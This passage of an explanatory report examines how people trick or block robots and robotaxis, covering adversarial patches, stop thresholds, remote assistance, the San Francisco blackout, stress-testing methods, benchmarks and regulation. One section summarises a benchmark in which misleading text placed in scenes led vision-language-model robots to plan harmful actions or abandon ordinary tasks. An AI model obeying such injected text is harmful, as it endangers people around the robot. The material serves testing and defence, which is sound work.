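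The experiment also favoured the defence in ways that a real attacker might not. Malone and colleagues altered the numerical features extracted from images rather than placing anything in the scene. They also decided in advance that changing speed would reduce attacks. They present speed as a stand-in for other choices, such as a different route or sensor, but changing speed won't remove a poster from a corridor. Their simulated detector missed attacks at random, whereas an adaptive attacker would look for an attack that it always misses.

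### When the object is really there

These checks help little against the cone that protesters put on a robotaxi's bonnet. A patch filter has nothing to remove. Camera and lidar both detect the cone, and its shape and shadow are those of a cone, so better perception only raises the software's confidence that something is in the way. A detector of unusual inputs might raise an alarm because cones don't normally stand on bonnets, but the cone would still be there.

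Checking the sensor reports would not have kept Apollo and Autoware from stopping for the boxes beside the lane, because the planners already had the correct position of every object. Nor would it help when a person stands in front of a delivery robot. Any deception concerns why the person or object is there, which none of these sensors measures. An impostor directing traffic makes a real gesture in a real vest, so cameras at every angle would record the same scene.

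A robot could learn to recognise some of these situations as likely pranks, but if it ignored everything it classified as a trick, it would hit the prankster. A projected figure is different because the robot can safely drive through it once it is sure that nothing solid is there.

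## What a robot should do when it is unsure or blocked

A robot can rarely be certain that the way ahead is clear, so its designers have to decide how much doubt should make it stop. Stopping for a projected figure wastes a little time, while driving into a real person may kill them. A planner can compare the two errors by multiplying the probability of each by the harm it would do.

### How much doubt is enough

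The comparison has the same form as the one for deciding whether to obey a gesture. If *p* is the probability of a real hazard ahead, *H* the cost of hitting it and *N* the cost of a needless stop, driving on has an expected cost of *pH* and stopping has one of (1 − *p*)*N*. The robot should therefore stop when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*N*, or equivalently *p* > *N* / (*H* + *N*)

Suppose a robot is penalised 10,000 points for a collision and 1 point for a needless stop (the penalties and probabilities in this example are made up). It should then stop whenever the probability of a hazard is above about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. If that probability is one in 100,000 on an ordinary stretch of street, the robot drives on.

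Suppose somebody stands a cardboard figure at the kerb, and the robot detects a figure there in 90% of cases with a real hazard and in one in 1,000 cases without one. Detecting the cardboard figure raises the robot's estimate of the probability of a hazard to about 0.9%, far above the threshold, so the robot stops. The trick is easy because it only has to raise that estimate from tiny to small.

Under the same rule, making the robot drive into something is much harder. If the robot assigns a 99% probability to a person being in its path, an attacker would have to cut those odds by a factor of nearly a million before driving on became the better choice. But this protects people only if the detector doesn't discard detections of them before the planner can account for the risk.

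A robot could learn to discount a common trick, but it would then also discount real hazards that look like the trick. If pranksters put out so many figures that one appeared in a tenth of harmless cases, the probability of a hazard after detecting a figure would fall to about 0.009%. Under the rule, the robot would then drive on even when the figure was a child about to run into the road.

The cost of a needless stop also depends on where it happens. The table keeps the cost of a collision at 10,000 points.

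| Where the robot would stop | Cost of a needless stop | Stop if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 1 | 0.01% |
| Fast road with traffic close behind | 50 | 0.5% |
| In front of an ambulance | 1,000 | 9% |

The last row shows a weakness in the formula, which treats one person's injury and another's delay as interchangeable. Few people would accept a 9% chance of hitting a pedestrian to let an ambulance through. A robot in that position needs a better option than driving on or stopping where it is.

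### When the stop itself does harm

An automated vehicle that can't continue is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it has usually stopped. It might pull onto the hard shoulder or brake in its lane. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for doing so, including sensor faults, fog and objects on the road. They stress that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available at the time, so it may not be safe, and it can become more dangerous as the traffic changes.

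Kröger and Brettin then ask whether the stopped vehicle should stay where it is, rejoin the traffic or "limp" to a better place. There is a strong reason to move a car stopped in a motorway lane to the shoulder, but a damaged car might swerve into a faster lane, or the remote operator might lose the connection halfway. They conclude that an operator may sometimes have only unacceptable options, and suggest keeping a car off roads where an emergency stop would leave it in an unacceptable position. Their analysis concerns private cars and includes no measured risks.

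A robot that is waiting for a person to move isn't necessarily in a minimal risk condition, since its software may be working normally and ready to drive, but it holds up the traffic behind it either way.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 public reports of trouble with autonomous vehicles and robots. In Austin, Texas, a robotaxi stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance crew heading to a shooting that killed three people. In Hollywood, a delivery robot blocked a fire engine. In San Francisco, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not clear the road. Nothing suggests that anyone staged these incidents.

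Tandon and colleagues call their collection a small sample, and five of the 11 entries come from a single legislative hearing. Without the number of trips or stops, the entries can't show how often stopping does harm. Some entries also describe failures to stop. In one, vehicles drove through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines, and in another, a vehicle drove away from police officers during a stop. A rule that made robots less likely to stop could make such failures more common.

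Even an ordinary stop can contribute to a crash. In Denver, a Waymo car stopped in a travel lane and a van stopped behind it. A third vehicle then hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. According to CBS Colorado's *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash*, the drivers had minor injuries, and police cited the one who hit the van. Waymo says its car was yielding to a pedestrian who was waiting on the kerb and later crossed, but the van's driver says he saw nobody crossing. If Waymo is right, the car had a reason to stop, but stopping still put the people behind it at risk.

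### Slowing down, looking again and going around

Slowing down gives the planner a third choice. Suppose it carries a penalty of 0.1 points and reduces the expected penalty for meeting a hazard from 10,000 points to 500, because a slower robot can usually still stop in time. With the quiet-street figures, the robot should drive on when *p* is below about 0.001%, slow down when it is between 0.001% and 0.18%, and stop when it is higher. If the robot could not slow down, it should stop whenever *p* is above 0.01%.

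The cardboard figure, with a 0.9% probability of a hazard, would still stop the robot at first, but the robot can keep gathering evidence while stopped. Suppose a longer look finds no movement in 95% of harmless cases and in 1% of cases with a real hazard. If the robot detects no movement, the probability of a hazard falls to just under 0.01%, and the robot can pass slowly after a prank delay of a few seconds.

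Looking again doesn't help if the obstacle is real, such as a person who refuses to move. If the robot also can't back away or take another route, its remaining options are help from a remote operator or from staff who come to it.

Each step also needs a time limit. Without one, a robot can repeat the same step forever, as Apollo's planner did when it waited for parked bicycles. If the limit is short, human staff have to handle many problems that would have resolved themselves, but a long limit keeps the road blocked.

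### Advice from a remote operator

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote assistance works. Waymo replied that its software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, and an available agent with the right training answers it. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car remains in control and can reject the advice. Waymo says that advice arrives within seconds of a request on average, and that the software resolves most requests before an agent answers.

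The companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Tesla's operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo's agents can't drive its cars, but a specialist team has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, the team had used it only in training. One of Aurora's lorries would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered its request, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

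Remote advice can also be wrong. According to the senator's office, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, although the companies told the senator that their vehicles would reject dangerous guidance. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't calculate how often the advice is bad.

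### Hundreds of cars with the same question

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation and wait for an answer before crossing. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

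According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, some signals failed as early as noon without causing the cars notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its ride service.

A modest rise in requests for help can cause a long queue. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars. If each agent could handle any request in 30 seconds, the team could answer 140 a minute. The agents would keep up with 130 requests a minute, but at 160 the backlog would grow by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars would be waiting, and each new request would wait more than two minutes for an agent. Stationary cars would also hold up traffic, which could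 cause other cars to send requests.

Waymo plans its staffing from expected trips and from past requests by city and time of day. This works well when cars run into trouble at different times, but a blackout gives them all the same problem at once.

During the outage, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops, or about two per car. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion, so it overstates the number of failures at dark signals. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the stops lasted.

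A small share of the stops did serious harm. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was meant to help with stuck cars, but the surge in requests slowed it too.

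Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The staffing and the late suspension support his view, but the software also contributed because its designers had made it wait for confirmation. Waymo said it had introduced these confirmation checks out of caution when its service was smaller.

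Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about unlit traffic lights. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This reduces the agents' workload, but the software then makes more decisions without their confirmation. Waymo has not published figures on how the change affects delays or errors at junctions.

Like the blackout, which nobody staged, a large, coordinated protest could produce many requests at once. Kröger and Brettin cite an ISO standard that could make such a surge harder to clear. It always requires human interaction before a vehicle can resume driving after a minimal risk condition, so if hundreds of robots stopped this way, each would need a person's attention.

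### When someone has to come to the robot

Some blocked robots need staff to come and move them. After the blackout, Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, objected to responders becoming "default roadside assistance", a role that takes them away from emergencies.

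A California law required companies to provide, by July 2026, a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. That would prevent another 53-minute wait, but a deputy fire chief told the supervisors that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car. The company then needs somebody nearby, and in a blackout its crews have to get through the same congestion as everyone else.

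### Recording and prosecuting pranksters

Companies can also try to discourage people from stopping robots. If a prankster values the fun at $20 and the fine is $500, the fine outweighs the fun only if the prankster expects a more than 4% chance of having to pay it. A robot's cameras raise that chance by recording faces and number plates, and consistent reporting lets investigators connect incidents that would look trivial separately.

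Identifying the person responsible is often not the main obstacle, however. Waymo's investigators identified the man who trapped its cars in Denver, but a prosecutor initially declined to charge him. Police sometimes act, as the arrest in Philadelphia shows, but it is unclear whether that arrest will deter other people. Published measurements of how prosecution affects tricks on robots are hard to find.

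Deterrence works best on adults who would rather not be caught. Young children may not think about penalties, and a protester may welcome an arrest for the publicity. In a crowd, it is hard to establish who did what. Recording more people to help identify those responsible also affects everyone who walks past. A company that reports every awkward encounter may accuse someone who stopped in front of a robot because they were confused or unwell.

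Prosecuting people who deliberately stop cars can reduce the number of these stops, but even a successful prosecution comes too late to help the passengers in a blocked car. It also has no effect on stops caused by blackouts, fog or the planner's own mistakes.

### More caution or fewer stops

People who favour caution can point out that a delay, unlike a death, is usually temporary. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in the city. This is the company's own comparison, and it doesn't isolate the effect of stopping readily, since human drivers' crashes include those caused by drunk driving. More direct evidence comes from cars that should have stopped or stayed put, such as those that entered closed freeway lanes and the one that passed the school bus.

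The delayed ambulance, the blocked firefighters and the collision in Denver are arguments for reducing needless stops. A robot that stops readily also gives pranksters more opportunities. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake.

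Much of this evidence is about how long the robots stood still and where. Waiting ten seconds at a dark junction is a sensible precaution, but a car that waits ten minutes for its company to answer may block an ambulance. Companies could reduce that harm by answering faster, choosing better places to stop and keeping crews nearby, without making their cars less cautious around people.

Less disruptive stops would justify more caution. If a needless stop on the quiet street carried a penalty of 0.1 points instead of 1, the threshold for stopping would fall from 0.01% to 0.001%. Pranksters would also achieve less with each trick. But these benefits depend on having enough staff and somewhere to pull over, and a robot surrounded by a crowd may have neither a clear path to the kerb nor anyone close enough to help.

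## How robustness is tested and what the benchmarks measure

A company needs to know how often people can fool its robots before it decides how readily they should stop. For example, to test how a delivery robot reacts when someone steps towards the kerb as if to cross and then stays put, engineers can use recorded images, a simulator, a closed track or the street. Each of these settings is more realistic than the one before, but the engineers can run fewer trials and have less control over them.

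### From recorded images to public roads

With recorded images, engineers can run the detector on thousands of people at kerbs, count how many it misses, and repeat the same test whenever the software changes. They can also feed a recording through the planner and check whether it would brake, as Wan and colleagues did with the boxes beside a lane. But the person in the recording makes the same movements whatever the robot does, so the test can't show whether braking would have encouraged a second feint.

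In a closed-loop simulation, the robot's movement changes what its simulated sensors pick up next, and simulated people can react to it. Engineers can stage a collision thousands of times without hurting anybody, but the simulated people behave only as programmed. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) notes that simulators such as CARLA give precise control but are much less realistic than photographs and take a lot of work to fill with varied scenes. Studies run in simulation also don't always measure how the whole system behaves. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) ran physical attacks live in CARLA, but its results tables for those attacks show how well YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 detected objects.

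A test track adds real sensors, brakes and weather. An actor there can pretend to step off the kerb, but jumping in front of a moving car is too dangerous, so testers use mannequins for such cases, and these can't improvise. Track tests are also slow. The study of sign attacks on four commercial cars included only three runs for each combination.

On public roads, strangers try tricks that no engineer has thought of, but testers can't control how often this happens. If *n* independent encounters produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Suppose somebody feints at the robot on one trip in 1,000. A fleet that makes 100,000 trips would meet about 100 feints, and even if it handled them all correctly, its true failure rate on feints could still be as high as about 3%. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet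 would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no more deadly than American drivers.

Good results on lower-level tests can't replace higher-level tests. Ma and colleagues argue that safety is not compositional, meaning that parts or actions that are safe individually can combine into unsafe behaviour.

### High perception scores and a collision

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for perception errors that would barely lower a detector's score but still cause a car to crash. Their main measure was the nuScenes detection score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and combines average precision with errors in each object's position, direction and other properties.

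Researchers ran two planners through five traffic situations in the CARLA simulator and inserted errors between perception and planning. First they deleted one vehicle at a time from the planner's input to find which deletions caused a collision. For each of those vehicles, they searched for the shortest gap in detection that still caused one. Then they randomly restored some of the missing detections and shifted others slightly, keeping a change only if the score rose and the car still crashed.

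| Situation | Vehicle detections missed | Average position error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 148 of 475 | 6 cm | 0.81 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 67 of 682 | Under 1 cm | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 22 of 728 | 10 cm | 0.96 |
| Turning right | 27 of 627 | 2 cm | 0.97 |
| Turning left | 1 of 390 | 6 cm | 0.98 |

On the left turn, one missed detection and some small shifts in position and direction were enough to cause a collision. Most of the errors the search found scored better than 99% of a leading camera and lidar detector's results on real recordings. The score averages over all vehicles and moments, but a collision can depend on one vehicle at one moment. The search concentrated its errors on such cases and left almost everything else correct.

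The team also tried a score that penalises the longest continuous gap in detection, because a tracker can usually bridge short gaps. The search then used small errors in position and direction instead of missed detections, and in four of the five situations it still found crashes that scored at least 0.97.

These errors may be very rare by chance. When the team altered them slightly at random, many of the crashes disappeared, although the detection score stayed high. The team had also tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical errors for each situation, but by the 3/*n* rule that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate the total probability of such errors. They didn't show that a person could cause such errors with a costume or an object. The other vehicles in their tests also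 followed fixed paths. But an attacker who chooses where and when to act has some control over the timing and location of errors, which the average score doesn't measure.

### Searching for the pedestrian who causes a crash

Random simulation rarely produces a crash, so engineers also use programs that search for one. In adaptive stress testing, a program controls the uncertain parts of a scene, such as a pedestrian's movements, and looks for the most likely way the system could fail. Researchers had already used the method on aircraft collision avoidance, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019).

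Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At each time step, the program chose how each pedestrian accelerated and how much noise to add to the car's measurements. It then received a reward:

- 0 if the car hit a pedestrian
- −10,000 − 1,000 × *D* if time ran out without a collision, where *D* is the distance in metres between the car and the nearest pedestrian
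- −log(1 + *M*) at every other step, where *M* measures how unusual the chosen actions were

*M* is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from the average. If a pedestrian's acceleration has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second squared (a made-up figure), an acceleration of 0.6 gives an *M* of 2 and a penalty of 1.1 points, while an acceleration of 3 gives an *M* of 10 and a penalty of 2.4 points. A run that ends with the pedestrian 2 metres from the car adds a penalty of 12,000 points. The program therefore learns to cause a collision, and then to cause it with more ordinary movements.

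The team compared two search methods. Tree search explores branching sequences of actions, while reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. A total reward closer to zero means a more plausible collision.

| Starting position | Tree search: simulator steps and reward | Reinforcement learning: simulator steps and reward | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian close to the lane | 491 million, −131 | 800,000, −62 | Pedestrian |
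| One pedestrian further back | 1.85 million, −38 | 800,000, −1.7 | Car |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion, −161 | 1 million, −52 | Pedestrian |

Reinforcement learning found more plausible collisions every time. The paper also says it needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search, but in the second row it needed 43%. The tree-search counts cover 100 repeats, so a single tree search in that row took fewer steps than reinforcement learning.

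The second row is the most useful to an engineer. The pedestrian walked into the road almost normally, and the car hit them because its software ignored anybody who had not yet left the kerb. Koren and colleagues suggest making the car take account of people before they step into the road. In the other two rows, a pedestrian moved towards the car, which doesn't show what to fix. The team proposes counting only collisions that are the car's fault, but that requires a formal definition of fault.

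The measure of likelihood is a bigger problem for staged behaviour. The pedestrian model assumes that people hold their course on average, so the search scores a sudden feint lower than an ordinary crossing. But a prankster chooses whatever movement works, however unusual. To find pranks, a tester could reduce the penalty for odd movement and reward needless stops instead of collisions, much as PlanFuzz did with objects beside the road.

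The first version of adaptive stress testing with reinforcement learning needed the simulator's internal data and a separate search for each starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes a later version that needs neither, which makes it easier to run tests with pedestrians starting from many places.

### Collecting many different failures

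Quality-diversity search collects many kinds of failure, whereas a search for the single worst case often finds something obvious, such as a user who always pushes the controls the wrong way. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used it to test a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The arm's software predicts which bottle the person wants and helps them reach it.

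The search program, MAP-Elites, fills a grid with scenarios. One axis is the distance between the bottles, and the other is how erratically the simulated person steers. Each cell keeps the scenario in which the arm took longest to reach the right bottle, with a limit of 10 seconds. The program starts with 100 random scenarios. It then repeatedly picks a stored scenario, changes it slightly, runs the new version, and stores it if its cell is empty or holds a scenario in which the arm took less time.

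After 10,000 scenarios, MAP-Elites had filled 63.0% of the grid, compared with 48.4% for random sampling and 38.9% for an ordinary optimiser. It also found a failure that surprised the researchers. When one bottle stood behind the other, the arm stopped at the nearer one even though the person steered almost perfectly towards the farther one. The researchers traced this to a formula that made any nearby bottle look like the likely target, and they reproduced such failures with a real arm and joystick.

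The arm doesn't move through shared space, but the method would suit a mobile robot. One axis could be how far from the robot a person steps out, and the other how abruptly they change direction. The grid would then show where the robot starts to fail. The choice of axes limits what a tester can learn from the grid. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had no axis for whether the bottles were in line, so they had to replay individual scenarios to find that this mattered.

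*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) describes a later framework that takes the same approach, but uses a neural network to predict the outcome of most scenarios and simulates only the promising ones. It sorts scenarios partly by how much confidence the robot placed in a wrong goal for the person. This separates failures in which the robot misread the person from those in which it inferred the goal correctly and still failed. For a blocked delivery robot, it would distinguish someone who feints from someone who just stands in the way.

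### What the benchmarks contain

A benchmark gives different teams the same test so they can compare results. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that public datasets for patch research are limited and that several teams have built their own. The larger benchmarks now include *PADetBench* (2024), which covers physical attacks on object detectors, and the collection that Zheng and colleagues used to compare patch filters.

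*REAP*, the most careful treatment of road signs, contains 14,651 real signs in street photographs from around the world. The researchers worked out the angle and lighting of each sign so that a program can add a patch that looks as if it were in the original photograph. They checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs, each showing a real sign with and without a printed patch.

They then compared this with the usual shortcut of pasting an artificial sign onto a background. The table shows how often a small patch made a detector miss or mislabel a sign it had detected without the patch.

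| Detector | Artificial signs | Real signs | Real signs, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 12.7% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 0.1% |

Tests on artificial signs overstated the danger for all three detectors and didn't reliably show which kinds of sign were most vulnerable. Lighting explained more of the gap between artificial and real signs than viewing angle did. Large, conspicuous patches still succeeded on more than 80% of real signs when the detector had no defence. After adversarial training, DINO did better with small patches than without any. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it partly learned to recognise the patches, and they call for more research before anyone relies on this result.

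The patch collection of Zheng and colleagues contains 94,000 images of scenes with people, compared with 1,011 and 9,266 in two earlier sets. Tests on it also showed that, as with the planners, a good score on an intermediate step didn't guarantee the best final result. Some teams had scored filters by how accurately they located patches. NAPGuard was best at that, but NutNet was better at preventing attacks from succeeding.

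Rare-object datasets test robots on things that nobody designed to deceive them. CODA, from 2022, contains 1,500 driving scenes with unusual objects, such as a dog crossing the road. Standard driving detectors found few of these objects, with an average recall of at most 12.8%. Bench2Drive, from 2024, tests rare situations on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, some of which include pedestrians who step out on cue.

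Social-navigation simulators test how robots move among people. SocNavBench replays the paths of real pedestrians, so its simulated people can't react to the robot. HuNavSim's simulated people do react, and one hostile type walks up to the robot and tries to block its path.

In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark for robots that use vision-language models. They added misleading text to images of 544 simulated indoor scenes and tested whether six models would plan something harmful, using 3,957 harmful goals and 1,632 ordinary tasks. The attacks' success rate ranged from 21% for Claude 3.5 to 75% for Qwen3-VL. Two existing defences reduced Qwen3-VL's rate only to 52% and 65%.

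Misleading text also caused denial of service, cutting GPT-4o's success rate at planning ordinary tasks from 53% to 13%. The paper reports a drop of 56.6%, but its own figures give a relative drop of about 75%. The programs that wrote and tested the text came from the same family as Qwen3-VL, which may help explain why that model did worst. GPT-4o judged whether attacks had succeeded, although it was also one of the models tested. All six models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current robots.

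| Benchmark | What it contains | What it scores | Recent or best-known result | Deliberately deceptive people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *REAP* | Patches on real road signs | Signs missed or mislabelled | 0.1% to 13% for small patches, after adversarial training | No people |
| Zheng and colleagues | Patches on people in photographs | Average precision for people | 76.5% with the best filter | Patterns added digitally, no staged movement |
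| CODA | Rare objects on real roads | Average recall | At most 12.8% in 2022 | None staged |
| Bench2Drive | Rare driving situations in simulation | Routes completed and rules broken | Changes with each new driving model | Scripted crossings, no deception |
| HuNavSim | Simulated people near a robot | Collisions, time, distance and other measures | No single headline score | One type blocks the robot openly |
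| Li and colleagues | Misleading text in simulated rooms | Harmful plans and failed tasks | 21% to 75% harmful plans | Text only |

None of these six includes a person who feints, impersonates a traffic officer or hides under a box. The acted gesture videos described earlier contain no impostors either. The Squad X game came closer because the Marines could try whatever they liked, but it had no published protocol. In their survey of navigation robots, Wang and colleagues found that researchers use many different measures of safety, and they called for standard ones. Smaller test sets with deceptive people may therefore exist.

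### Five successes in ten runs

If an attack succeeds in 5 of 10 runs, the obvious estimate of its success rate is 50%. To find the lowest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, a statistician asks which rate *p* would produce five or more successes only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(10, *k*) × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed from *k* = 5 to *k* = 10

Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to arrange *k* successes among ten runs. Solving for *p* gives a lower limit of about 19%, and the same calculation for five or fewer successes gives an upper limit of 81%. These limits form a 95% confidence interval, which narrows slowly as the number of runs grows.

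| Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 47% to 53% |

The best result in *Dynamic Deception* was five stops in ten runs, compared with three in ten for the plain flower picture. If the true rates were 50% and 30%, a study would need about 93 runs of each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Counting video frames as separate trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches in 540 frames, or 18 frames per patch. If, hypothetically, the correlation between frames of the same patch were 0.5, the 540 frames would carry about as much information as 57 independent ones.

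The choice of viewpoint can inflate an attack's reported success rate even when every trial is counted correctly. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time from any position, and a team tries it ten times from each of 20 positions. There is a 62% chance that at least one position will produce six or more successes. If the team reported only its best position, the attack would then appear to work most of the time. An attack's effectiveness can also vary with viewpoint. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the detector's average precision rose from about 60% close to the patch to 85% at 9 metres, so a study done only at close range would exaggerate the threat to a car that has to brake from further away.

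Researchers also need to know how often the robot fails without the attack. In one version of *REAP*, Faster R-CNN missed 50.5% of signs with small patches and 20.2% of signs without patches. The benchmark therefore counts only signs that the detector found without the patch, which gives the 39.2% in the table above.

The choice of detector can change the result just as much. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still includes YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. Its average precision ranged from 0.45% to 37.6%, depending on which model the team used to compute the patch. A strong attack result against an old detector, or with a patch computed on a matching model, doesn't show what would happen to a robot on sale today.

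Weak attackers, by contrast, make defences look better than they are. After adversarial training, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against Faster R-CNN when one patch had to work on every sign of a type. When the attacker computed a separate patch for each sign, the rate rose to 16.0%. An adaptive attacker could succeed even more often.

Some newer work makes such problems easier to spot. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) specifies tests at two sites, with parked and moving cars, in sun and shade. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) archives the individual results behind its success rates, so other researchers can recalculate the rates. Physical trials remain important because gains measured on digital images can collapse in the real world, as *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box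 Object Detection* (2026) notes.

### What the rules require

No major rule limits how often a robot may be fooled by people. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the sensors or software can't cope with a situation. Manufacturers who follow it must look for such situations and consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who trusts an assistance system too much and stops watching the road. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

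ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers, and deliberate abuse of a vehicle's features. It clearly covers situations such as a pedestrian in an odd costume. A passer-by who feints to make a car stop is harder to classify, because they are neither misusing the car as its driver nor attacking its computer. A manufacturer could test for this under either standard or neither.

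Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses deception more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, which would include adversarial patches. The article sets no pass mark, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

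Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, although lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. The Act excludes military systems entirely. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

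The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, matters more for many delivery and warehouse robots. It requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. It also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The first requirement covers tricks that make a robot hit somebody, but probably not tricks that leave it waiting harmlessly on a pavement, so most denial of service could remain untested.

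The United States relies more on action after a problem appears. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and none of those standards tests whether people can deceive an automated driving system. A manufacturer that decides a vehicle has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and then provide a free remedy, which can be a software update. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall.

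A recall therefore depends on someone noticing a pattern of failures in traffic. Waymo filed its hand-signal recall more than six months after the crash at the junction. California's condition for lifting its freeway ban comes closer to requiring tests, but it concerns cones that road crews put out. Waymo could meet that condition without testing how its cars respond to cones placed to trick them.
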